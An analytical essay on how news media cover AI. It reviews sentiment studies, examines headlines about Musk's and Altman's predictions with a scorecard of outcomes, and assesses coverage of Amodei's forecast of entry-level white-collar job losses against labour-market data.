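*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) covers the same three newspapers as Vicsek and colleagues, but in a much larger sample of 8,924 AI articles. The articles came from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and were published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stated the moral of each story in a sentence and then reduced it to a few keywords. Piper and Pearman classed keywords such as "risk", "privacy" and "accountability" as caution, and those such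 as "growth" and "progress" as innovation.

Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions. To find out whether this reflected a particular worry about AI, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles that had turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else. The models judged the articles' sentiment as follows:

| Articles judged negative (%) | North America | Other three regions |
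|---|---|---|
| Mainly about AI | 33 | 13 to 15 |
| Mainly about something else | 41 | 15 to 25 |

The North American newspapers were more negative than the others on both kinds of article, but less negative about AI than about other subjects. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. They conclude that most of the caution reflects a general habit of negative storytelling in North American news.

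The adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks. Piper and Pearman asked the models how each story represents AI, not how gloomy the story is overall. An article that represents AI badly will usually have a cautionary moral, so adjusting for how articles represent AI almost automatically removes much of the variation in cautionary morals. The question also suits articles that barely mention AI poorly, and some of these turned up only because of names like "Air India". Human raters found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant in a sample of 100 articles, but Piper and Pearman report no similar check of the sentiment labels.

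The regional gap looks more reliable. It remained when each newspaper was left out in turn and when the two models were analysed separately. But North America may not be the region that needs explaining. China Daily, for example, is state-run, and its editors may run positive stories about AI because the government wants to promote the industry.

Technology outlets were more upbeat. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025), by two researchers in South Carolina, covers 22,230 articles from ten websites, including TechCrunch, Wired and The Verge, up to July 2024. Software rated the text as positive, neutral or negative. Positive text generally outweighed negative text, especially at TechCrunch, which supplied the most articles, but Gizmodo leaned negative. The positive and negative shares both grew after ChatGPT's release, which the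 researchers read as a sign of polarization.

The software, trained on about 58 million tweets, measured the emotional tone of the words, which isn't the same as an opinion of AI. A report that AI can spot a deadly cancer early may contain a lot of frightening words, and a report on a start-up raising money may be full of congratulations but include nothing about whether the product works. The monthly results swung sharply, from 67 percent positive in April 2024 to more than half negative in July. Technology reporters' opinions are unlikely to have changed that quickly, so the swing probably reflects the events they were covering or noise in the measurement.

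### Why the results differ

| Study | Outlets | Period | What the researchers assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers | July 2021–June 2022 | Benefits and costs in articles | Benefits ahead, 46% to 37% |
| Magalhães and Smit | One newspaper each in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil | June 2020–Sept 2023 | Recurring themes | AI inevitable, outcome uncertain |
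| Piper and Pearman | 12 outlets in four regions | Jan 2022–Sept 2024 | Morals of stories | More caution in North America |
| *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* | Ten technology websites | 2006–July 2024 | Emotional tone of text | More positive than negative |

Studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. Before ChatGPT, many people knew AI mainly as a feature of other products, and one of the main complaints was that it didn't work well. Once millions of people were using a chatbot that could write essays, reporters had more reason to ask about cheating, jobs and regulation. A study that combines both periods may find an average tone that doesn't match the coverage in either.

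Piper and Pearman's regional gap suggests that coverage also varies by country, and it varies by type of outlet too. TechCrunch's readers include investors looking for companies to back, while many Washington Post readers follow politics and regulation, so the two newsrooms can write very different stories about the same development.

An outlet's political leaning can also affect which dangers it covers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared risk coverage in six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. Right-leaning American outlets most often covered malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones put more weight on social, economic and environmental harm. A count of negative articles could give both groups the same score. The sample was skewed towards free websites because the researchers' software could not retrieve paywalled articles.

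Finally, researchers who read only headlines may get a gloomier picture than those who read whole articles. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a study of British headlines from early 2023, in which just 13 percent concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The other 87 percent were not necessarily negative, since a headline such as "Google launches chatbot" is neutral. *The guarded engagement loop* describes a much larger study of headlines from around the world, in which most were neutral, though negative ones outnumbered positive ones.

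An editor writing a headline has room for only one point and usually picks the most striking. "AI agent loses customers' refunds" could sit above an article reporting, in its fourth paragraph, that the problem affected 30 people and that most users were satisfied. A coder who saw only the headline would record a cost, while one who read the whole article might record a benefit. These studies also covered different outlets and months, so nobody can say how much of the difference between them comes from coding headlines rather than full articles. Coding the headlines and full text of the same articles separately would isolate that effect.

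### Mostly industry voices, mostly cautious stories

Counts of who is quoted, such as the British study's finding that industry supplied a third of the sources, can't settle whether coverage is favourable. Suppose that an imaginary newspaper, the Courier, runs five stories about Tellmere in a year:

| Story | Industry sources quoted | Others quoted | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tellmere launches its agent | 3 | 1 | Benefits |
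| A call centre drops the agent after it mishandles refunds | 2 | 2 | Costs |
| Rival companies dispute the 90 percent figure | 4 | 0 | Costs |
| Tellmere's engineers admit that unusual complaints confuse the agent | 3 | 1 | Costs |
| A regulator asks for the trial records | 2 | 2 | Costs |

Fourteen of the 20 people quoted come from industry, yet four of the five stories stress costs. Some of the harshest criticism comes from Tellmere's competitors, who are industry sources too.

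Another newspaper, the Herald, also quotes 20 people in five stories, but only three work in the industry. The rest include customers who are glad to avoid the queue, a professor who admires the design and a minister who expects new jobs. All five stories stress benefits. A researcher who counted only how many of the people quoted work in the industry would think the Herald was the more sceptical newspaper.

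Neither measure determines the other, though the two may be related in practice. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 155 of the 208 articles cited somebody from a company, and these were more favourable than average. But about 47 of them stressed costs, roughly six in ten of all the articles that did so.

### How coverage affects what readers believe

Researchers know much more about what newspapers print than about how it affects readers. The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested the common complaint that stories about AI wiping out humanity make people forget about problems such as bias and misinformation.

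Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

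The headlines about extinction changed people's answers only slightly. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about the same as if one person in four had moved up one point and nobody else had changed their answer. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many tests they had run.

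The experiments showed no consistent sign that headlines about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third experiment, which had more participants, their rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

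Because participants were randomly assigned headlines, the experiment is strong evidence that headlines can cause a small change in stated beliefs, but weak evidence about the effect of years of news. Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, all making the same kind of point, and then answered survey questions. Outside the experiment, readers see mixed messages, skip most of them and talk to other people. Repeated coverage could have a larger effect than the experiment found, or the effect could fade within a day.

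Work on campaign messages also suggests that people respond more to dangers that affect their everyday lives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. But the study's aim was to find messages that would win support for regulating AI, and people may respond differently to news reports.

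*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reviews survey research showing that people's views of AI vary with their politics, where they live and how much science news they see. Science news could change people's views, or people who already like technology could read more about it, and a single survey isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 percent relied on surveys. Only 12.4 percent used survey experiments, which were not necessarily about news, and 3.2 percent analysed news coverage. Sanguinetti found that many researchers who had studied AI news called for work connecting it to public opinion, but hardly any had done it. A study that followed the same people for a year or more, recording what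 they read and what they believed, could show whether their reading or their beliefs changed first.

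## Elon Musk's and Sam Altman's predictions as headlines

An executive's forecast is easy to turn into news because the reporter needs only a quotation and a famous name. The American technology and media journalist Karl Bode uses the term "CEO said a thing!" journalism for coverage that repeats a business leader's claims with no context, correction or challenge (*"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, 2026).

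Bode also wrote mock rules for writing such stories. Under these rules, reporters must never challenge a CEO's claim, however many promises the CEO has broken, and must leave out useful history, such as the CEO's earlier statements that proved wrong. Readers can therefore recognise these stories by the lack of fact-checking and of any mention of the executive's last similar claim.

Most of Bode's examples are headlines. One is Fortune's *Elon Musk shares 4 bold predictions for the future of work* (Royle, 2026), whose full headline lists robot surgeons in three years, immortality and no need for retirement savings. Another is TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025).

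The article under the Musk headline is better than Bode's description suggests. Musk had been talking on the podcast Moonshots about Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. Fortune (2026) mentioned that Optimus had missed production targets, and ended with Bill Gates's view that AI is moving too fast for anyone to predict when it will replace workers. But the reporter quoted no surgeon, and repeated Musk's forecast that AGI would arrive in 2026 without mentioning that he had earlier predicted 2025.

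The word "immortality" is harder to defend. Musk called "longevity or semi-immortality" a solvable problem and gave no date. Fortune's other, milder headline for the same story, *Robot surgeons in 3 years, longer lifespans* (Royle, 2026), was closer to what he said.

Bode overstates the case too. In an earlier post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *'CEO Said a Thing' Journalism Props Up the Myth of Elon Musk*, Bode wrote that nothing in a Fortune headline about Musk was true. If that was the headline about surgeons, the complaint is clearly wrong, since Musk did make the predictions and nobody can yet know how many robots will be operating on people in 2029. The problem is that the headline gives a guess so much prominence and readers so little help in judging it.

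### From Altman's blog to the headlines

The TechRadar headline traces back to *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), a long personal post about OpenAI's first nine years that Altman published on January 5, 2025. In two neighbouring sentences, he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" and that in 2025 the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and have a real effect on what companies produce. He then described superintelligence as an aim "beyond that". He gave no date for AGI or superintelligence.

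TechRadar ran Altman's two sentences together, so that the year in which agents might start work became the year of AGI. It also said AGI was "also known as superintelligence", although Altman had distinguished them. The article reprinted his words directly below, where a careful reader could spot the mismatch. It also cited a researcher, Ben Goertzel, who had predicted AGI by 2029, and a website whose countdown to AGI had moved to 88 percent after Altman's post, but neither showed whether Altman had made the prediction in the headline. Bode's label doesn't quite fit this article, because Altman hadn't said what the headline attributed to him.

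Six weeks earlier, eWeek had published *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us* (Robb, 2024), based on an interview. The rest of the headline gave 2025 as the earliest date, which may have encouraged writers to read that date into the new post. A Ukrainian site repeated the error when it ran 112.ua's *Less than a year until superintelligence*, which contained the same phrase, "also known as superintelligence." Techopedia did consult outside experts for *Is Sam Altman Right About AGI Coming in 2025?* (2025), but the question was based on a forecast that the post didn't contain.

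The Guardian focused on the agents. Its headline, *'Virtual employees' could join workforce as soon as this year* (Milmo, 2025), kept Altman's uncertainty, although "virtual employees" was the newspaper's phrase, not his. Milmo also gave a commercial motive in the second sentence, writing that AI companies were looking for uses that would earn a return on their heavy investment.

Other outlets published stories that closely resemble Milmo's in the Guardian. BusinessCloud (2025) used almost the same opening, including the sentence about investment. The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune changed "could" to "will" in *Sam Altman predicts virtual employees will transform workforces this year* (2025). It also wrote that Altman had "outlined" how AI companies were pursuing returns on their investments, but Altman's post doesn't mention this, and Milmo had raised it as a reason for caution.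 Nukta's *Get ready* (2025) said the virtual employees "are joining" the workforce and presented the companies' search for returns as a trend towards applications that "yield substantial returns".

Two outlets did much more. VentureBeat (2025) pointed out that Altman's post gave no date for AGI, then cited a Bloomberg interview published the same day in which he said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term. It quoted enthusiasts and critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who listed failings of OpenAI's latest model. But it collected these reactions from social media and didn't ask anyone to examine the claim.

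Time explained what the claim meant and who stood to gain from it. It gave OpenAI's usual definition of AGI and described an agreement under which Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, would lose access to the company's models once OpenAI achieved AGI. The agreement reportedly defined AGI as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits and left the final decision to OpenAI's board. Time also reported that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, and cited a survey in which more than 2,700 AI researchers collectively gave a 10 percent chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027, if science continued without interruption.

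Two weeks after the post, Altman told fans to cut their expectations "100x" in response to rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. He wrote that the company had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, traced the rumours to hints from OpenAI's own employees and a post by the writer Gwern Branwen. This otherwise careful report mistakenly presents the phrase "a few thousand days" as part of Altman's January post, but he had used it the previous September.

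In June, Altman published another essay about the future. TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* suggested the essay could be read as an attempt to explain why AGI had not arrived yet. In January, TechRadar had told readers to expect AGI that year.

### How the predictions turned out

A forecast can be judged right or wrong only if it has a date and an agreed test. Tellmere's chief executive predicted that most call centres would run without people within three years, but left unclear whether a call centre with one human supervisor would count. Many of Musk's and Altman's forecasts also lack a clear test, or have no date. The outcomes below are as of early December 2026.

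Musk's forecasts:

- 2016: within two years, owners would be able to summon a Tesla from across the country, as Chirinos (2022) recounts. Missed.
- 2022: AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Open. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, offered to bet against him.
- April 2024: AI would be smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years", according to Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years...*. Asked in May how long until AGI, Musk again answered "next year", as Gizmodo (2025) reports. Missed, as Musk's later dates imply.
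- 2025: Tesla would run robotaxis in Austin on June 22 with nobody supervising from inside the car. Missed. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* notes that the service began that day with safety drivers.
- December 2025 and January 2026: AGI would come in 2026. Open until the end of the month.
- January 2026: xAI, Musk's AI company, would release its model Grok 5 in the first quarter, according to a transcript of the Moonshots interview in The Singju Post (2026). Missed. In September he was still describing it as a future model.
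- Early 2026: this was "the year of the Singularity", a remark quoted by Electrek (2026). Too vague to judge.
- January 2026: by 2030, AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined, and Optimus robots that are great surgeons would probably outnumber human surgeons. Open.
- July 2026: AI might surpass human intelligence within five years, as reported by Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*. Open, and unclear about whose intelligence.
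- August 2026: AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. Open.
- September 2026: AGI would be Grok 5, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. Open.

Altman's forecasts:

- September 2024: superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", as Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, reported. Too vague. Three thousand days end in December 2032 and five thousand in 2038, and Altman claimed only that it was possible.
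- January 2025: AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change companies' output. Too vague, because "may" covers either result and Altman named no measure of output.
- January 2025: AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term. Open until January 2029.
- January 2025: OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month. Came true.
- June 2025: agents would soon be able to work for days at a time, according to Fortune (2025). Came true.
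- June 2025: in 2026, AI systems would be able to work out novel insights, a forecast summarized in *Sam Altman AI Predictions 2026* (Lalwani, 2026). Came true.
- June 2025: in 2026, businesses would be able to hand AI a hugely important problem and pay for enough computing power to solve it, a remark that Stuff (2025) treated as hype. Hard to judge without knowing which problems he meant.
- September 2025: models in 2026 could be "quite surprising", and AI might do 30 to 40 percent of today's economic tasks in the "not very distant future", as Fortune (2025) reported. Too vague.
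- Undated: AI would probably replace most of the jobs people do today. Withdrawn. In May 2026 Altman called himself "pretty wrong" about an AI jobs apocalypse, according to Gadget Review's *Sam Altman Walks Back AI Jobs Apocalypse Warning Ahead of IPO Season*.

Altman's forecast about novel insights is the most impressive success among these predictions. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and teams of agents had worked on such problems for days at a time. Anyone who dismissed everything Altman said in 2025 as sales talk would have dismissed an accurate forecast.

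Musk has missed every deadline on the list that has already passed. The list can't be used to work out how often he is right, because several of the examples come from people who were looking for failures. Keenable lists only forecasts that failed, and another Gizmodo article collects only Musk's broken promises and wrong predictions. Chirinos, who considered Musk's predictions on any subject, found some of them "spot-on".

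Altman's record also looks better partly because of how he writes. He uses words such as "may" and "possible", which make a forecast harder to prove wrong. Musk tends to name a year, which makes a stronger headline but also makes his errors easier to spot. He has also given several dates within a short period. In July 2026 he spoke of five years, but by the end of August he expected AI to be superhuman at all digital work within 16 months. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus argued that Musk had just moved his 2024 forecast from 2025 to 2027. The earlier forecast was about AI smarter than any one person, which is different from AI that is superhuman at every digital task, but Marcus is right that readers of the new forecast needed to be told about the old one. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars each time and got no reply.

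Whether Musk was right about 2026 could depend on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that GPT-6 Astra might mark its arrival. If Brockman was right, Musk's date was correct, though a rival company built the system. But when an X user asked Musk that same month how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he replied that Grok 5 would be AGI.

### Does their power make every remark news?

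Editors can defend these stories by pointing out that Musk and Altman direct vast spending and can move markets. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by January 2025, so Altman's belief that he knew how to build AGI mattered to Microsoft's shareholders whether or not he was right. An investor site listed Fortune's article *Robot surgeons in 3 years, longer lifespans* as news about Tesla's shares.

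Musk's remarks matter to investors, which is a good reason to report them and also to check them. An investor deciding whether to buy Tesla shares needs to know about missed production targets more than a casual reader does. Electrek, an electric-vehicle site, reported Musk's AI claims alongside Tesla's second year of falling sales and argued that he was tying the company to the excitement about AI. Electrek was guessing at his motive, but the sales figures are the kind of context investors need.

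The dates also weaken the defence. The Moonshots interview was released on January 6, 2026, so traders could have listened to it almost a week before Fortune's stories ran. Fortune (2026) published a story about Musk's advice on retirement savings on January 12, the four predictions on January 13, and *Elon Musk says humans are 'pre-programmed to die' and longevity is 'solvable'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) on January 14. On January 19, Fortune (2026) ran a story about Musk's prediction that work would become optional, with a note that a version had appeared the previous November. In June, it ran an Altman forecast from the previous September under a new headline, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

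Old forecasts are unlikely to move markets again, but they may still draw readers. Musk already appeared in 12 percent of the articles in the 2018 British study, and by mid-2026 Fortune's archive of stories tagged with Altman's name filled 43 pages. Those stories include ordinary news, such as an attack on his house, so the page count reflects his fame rather than how often Fortune repeated his claims.

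Headlines about executives' remarks are easiest to defend when the remarks bear on a decision. Time explained that Altman's use of the word AGI could matter financially because of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Musk, by contrast, mentioned no product, investment or date when he gave his thoughts on ageing.

The missing context can fit in a headline. Gizmodo's headline about Musk's 2026 date for AGI included the fact that he had predicted 2025 the year before. In July 2026 Fortune published *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and the rest of the headline gave an expert's objection to Altman's evidence. The same reporter had written the January story about Musk and death, so one reporter at one outlet can present such claims with or without such context.

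### Rewriting the story with a checklist

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, published a list of common faults in AI reporting two months before ChatGPT appeared. They had analysed more than 50 articles from major publications, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gives an example of each fault, and one of the examples is a Financial Times article that quoted Altman comparing AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Eight of the eighteen apply to stories about executives' predictions:

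| Pitfall | Example from the stories about Altman and Musk |
|---|---|
| 5. Hyperbole | TechRadar wrote that ChatGPT "changed everything almost overnight" |
| 6. Uncritical comparison with historical transformations | The Financial Times article quoting Altman |
| 7. Unjustified claims about future progress | TechRadar gave no evidence that AGI would arrive in 2025 |
| 11. Treating company spokespeople as neutral parties | TechRadar left out OpenAI's financial interest in the claim |
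| 12. Repeating PR terms | Several outlets repeated Altman's phrase "join the workforce" |
| 13. No discussion of limitations | TechRadar mentioned lost jobs but not what AI agents still did badly |
| 14. Playing limitations down | Fortune left Gates's doubts about AI forecasts until the end |
| 15. Presenting critics as sceptics | VentureBeat called Marcus a "perennial OpenAI skeptic" |

The last of these is the habit that Barakat found in the New York Times. The label is accurate for Marcus, but it gives readers a reason to discount his points before reading them.

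Kapoor and Narayanan chose their examples to illustrate faults, so the list can't show how common each one is. A reporter also can't use it to tell which forecasts will fail. Their example of an unjustified claim about the future is a New York Times passage predicting that clumsy chatbots would eventually become truly conversational and learn people's habits. That prediction has largely come true. Their objection that the article offered no evidence still holds, but a reporter who followed the rule by omitting every bold forecast would have omitted this one too.

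The teaching handbook *Reporting Artificial Intelligence* reprints the list, and Kapoor later wrote a guide for reporters with Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen. In an interview for that guide, quoted by Princeton CITP, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane complained that reporters tend to repeat whatever a model's producer says and "just end up becoming a PR machine themselves".

TechRadar could have avoided most of these pitfalls with facts that were available in January 2025. Its story might have opened like this:

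> **Altman says OpenAI knows how to build AGI but gives no date**
>
> Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that the company is "confident" it knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI has defined as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. He offered no evidence and did not say when it would arrive. Altman also wrote that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, "may" begin to change what companies produce this year. OpenAI, which loses billions of dollars a year, is reportedly preparing to launch an agent. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, the combined estimate was a 10 percent chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027, if science continues without interruption.

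The new headline will probably attract fewer clicks than one about superintelligence arriving this year. It keeps Altman's claim, which was news, and drops the date he never gave. The second paragraph covers what OpenAI might gain and includes an outside estimate for readers to compare with his confidence, without calling anyone a sceptic.

Readers still can't tell from this version whether OpenAI knew how to build AGI, because any evidence was inside the company. The reporter could have asked Altman what a system would have to do for him to call it AGI, and by what date he would admit he was wrong, then printed his answer or reported that he refused to give one.

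## Dario Amodei's forecast of white-collar job losses

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could soon eliminate much entry-level office work. Eighteen months later, the forecast was still making headlines. By then, rival executives had attacked it, politicians had cited it, and economists had begun to publish relevant data. Amodei's forecast includes the unemployment rate, which the US government publishes every month, whereas Musk's forecasts about AGI depend on how the term is defined.

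### What Amodei told Axios

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 28, 2025) opens with the claim that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in the next one to five years. The interviewers, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, were paraphrasing Amodei. In the closest direct quotation, he imagines a future where cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios called this "one very possible scenario" in his mind. Readers therefore don't know how he phrased the 50 percent, how likely he thought it was, or whether both figures had the same deadline.

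In the article's scenario, AI companies keep improving their models, the government neither regulates them nor warns the public, and most workers take no notice. Then, "almost overnight", employers stop advertising new jobs, stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace their remaining staff with AI. Amodei said he was speaking out so that governments and companies would prepare. If their preparations prevented the losses, his forecast would look wrong because people had acted on his warning.

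Axios gave little evidence for the forecast. It listed job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and the security company CrowdStrike, about 8,000 in all, but quoted only CrowdStrike as giving AI as a reason. It also cited an article by a LinkedIn executive, a prediction by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg about AI engineers, and its own conversations with "scores of CEOs". But Anthropic's usage data at the time showed that people were mainly using AI to help with their work, not to replace it. Nothing in the article shows where the figure of 50 percent came from. Two days later, a columnist at CNN (2025) pointed out that Amodei had cited no research for it.

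In a section headed "The other side", the article gave Sam Altman's view that a lamplighter from the past would find today's prosperity unimaginable. Altman sells the same kind of technology as Amodei, and the article quoted no economist.

### From "half" to "all"

Fortune published its own version by 11:27 that morning. In it, Morris (2025) told readers that their fears about AI taking jobs were "absolutely correct". Other outlets followed within a day or so, and some made the claim stronger. The headline of eWeek's version, Shein's *Anthropic CEO* (2025), replaced "could" with "will soon". NextShark's *AI could wipe out half of white-collar entry jobs, experts warn* attributed one executive's forecast to "experts". Becker's Hospital Review's headline, *AI job disruption could lead to 20% unemployment in 5 years*, gave only the top of the range.

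Amodei repeated the warning to CNN's Anderson Cooper on May 29. CNN (2025) headlined a clip of the interview with the claim that AI could wipe out "all white collar entry level jobs", twice the share Axios had reported. In the same interview, Amodei said he had no exact timeline (Maruf, *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview*), but this got much less attention than the five-year timeframe.

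The best of these early stories was Duffy's *Why this leading AI CEO is warning the tech could cause mass unemployment*, also for CNN. Duffy noted that Anthropic was selling AI on the promise that it could work for nearly a full working day, and gave the sceptics' arguments. She also reported Amodei's estimate that 60 percent of AI use assisted people and 40 percent automated their work, and quoted an economist, Anton Korinek, who said intelligent machines might learn the new jobs faster than people could.

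The story identified Korinek only as a professor at the University of Virginia. But Anthropic had put him on its Economic Advisory Council a month earlier, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications* shows. He had studied the economics of AI for years and might well have said the same thing without the appointment. Readers still needed to know about the appointment, because he was the only economist in a story about Anthropic's forecast. By September 2026 he worked for the company as head of its economic studies of transformative AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026).

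Political figures took up the forecast almost at once. Steve Bannon, a senior official in Donald Trump's first administration, predicted in the original Axios story that AI job losses would be a major issue in the 2028 election. Barack Obama shared the article on social media that week, and Senator Bernie Sanders has cited the forecast to argue for protecting workers.

Amodei's forecast was still in the news in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) left "entry-level" out of its headline, which makes the claim far larger. Later that month, IBTimes UK published *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026). A reader who saw "within five years" that month would think the period ended in 2031, but the period Axios reported ends in May 2030.

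### An argument among executives

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of most of the chips that AI companies use, answered a question about the forecast at a press briefing in Paris on June 11, 2025. He said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025). Most of his answer was about who should build AI. He accused Amodei of believing that the technology was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should make it. On jobs, he said that some would disappear, many new ones would appear, and more productive companies hire more people.

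Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only his company could build safe AI, and that he stood by his concern about entry-level jobs. The two companies spent much of the exchange on a question Huang had not been asked, and neither gave any evidence about employment.

Huang returned to the subject in July. *Jensen Huang says AI isn't likely to cause mass layoffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported his view that mass job losses would come only if "the world runs out of ideas". Fortune (2025) covered Amodei's response to Huang in August. The following May, Ma (2026) reported Huang's complaint about a "God complex" among chief executives who predict mass job losses. Fortune published all four of these stories. Each reply gave it a reason to run another story, although there was no new information about jobs.

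Huang knows the industry, but Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who wants to build AI and stands to lose if fear of unemployment leads to restrictions. Coverage that includes his rebuttal to Amodei looks balanced, but it presents the views of two executives with business interests at stake and doesn't help readers decide who is right.

The quotations in four of the stories show how little room economists had:

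| Story | People quoted | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Amodei, Altman, Zuckerberg, Bannon, LinkedIn's Aneesh Raman | None |
| Duffy | Amodei, Korinek, the futurist Tracey Follows | One, an Anthropic adviser |
| Maruf | Amodei | None |
| Nolan | Huang, an Anthropic spokesperson | None |

Four stories are too few to represent all the coverage, and other coverage did include economists. An Axios newsletter reported the same week that many economists expected a less extreme outcome, a point missing from the original interview.

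A labour economist could have asked which jobs count as entry-level, how fast employers adopt new software, and how long it takes people who lose one kind of office job to find another. The answers largely determine whether the forecast is plausible.

### Young workers and everyone else

The best-known evidence for Amodei's forecast is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. After allowing for shocks that affected whole companies, the researchers found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The decline was sharpest where AI tends to do the work itself, and it remained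 when the researchers left out technology firms.

This is a relative decline in a group of occupations, so it doesn't mean that 16 percent of all entry-level office jobs have disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with AI being the cause, and the results don't prove that it was. Their introduction mentions Amodei's forecast but cites Morris's rewrite in Fortune instead of the interview.

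In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment company Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring exposure to AI by how people actually use Claude. After 2023, they found no detectable change in employment in highly exposed occupations relative to the others, but real wage growth in the exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent. This wage effect was largest for low earners and not significant for top earners.

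Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, also saw no significant effect of AI on the labour market as a whole. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory found unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates than among people in less exposed jobs. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, but he acknowledged that companies had slowed their hiring of young people for exposed jobs.

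These findings can all be true. Suppose a call centre with 200 staff, 20 of them in their early twenties, buys Tellmere's agent. It dismisses nobody, but it doesn't replace ten of the young workers when they leave for other jobs. The centre now has half as many young workers but only 5 percent fewer staff overall, and none of its workers has become unemployed. The graduates who would have filled those ten places may be working in cafés or still studying. If they are unemployed and have never had a job, statisticians can't assign them to an occupation, so a comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations could miss them.

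Unemployment in the United States was 4.0 percent in November 2026, slightly lower than in June. This is weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, because the rate counts only people who are looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the rate fell because thousands of people had left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. One month's figures can't show whether AI contributed to the losses, and the largest loss Rainey lists, 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, was mostly outside the white-collar work Amodei's forecast covered.

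### What Anthropic's economists think it would take

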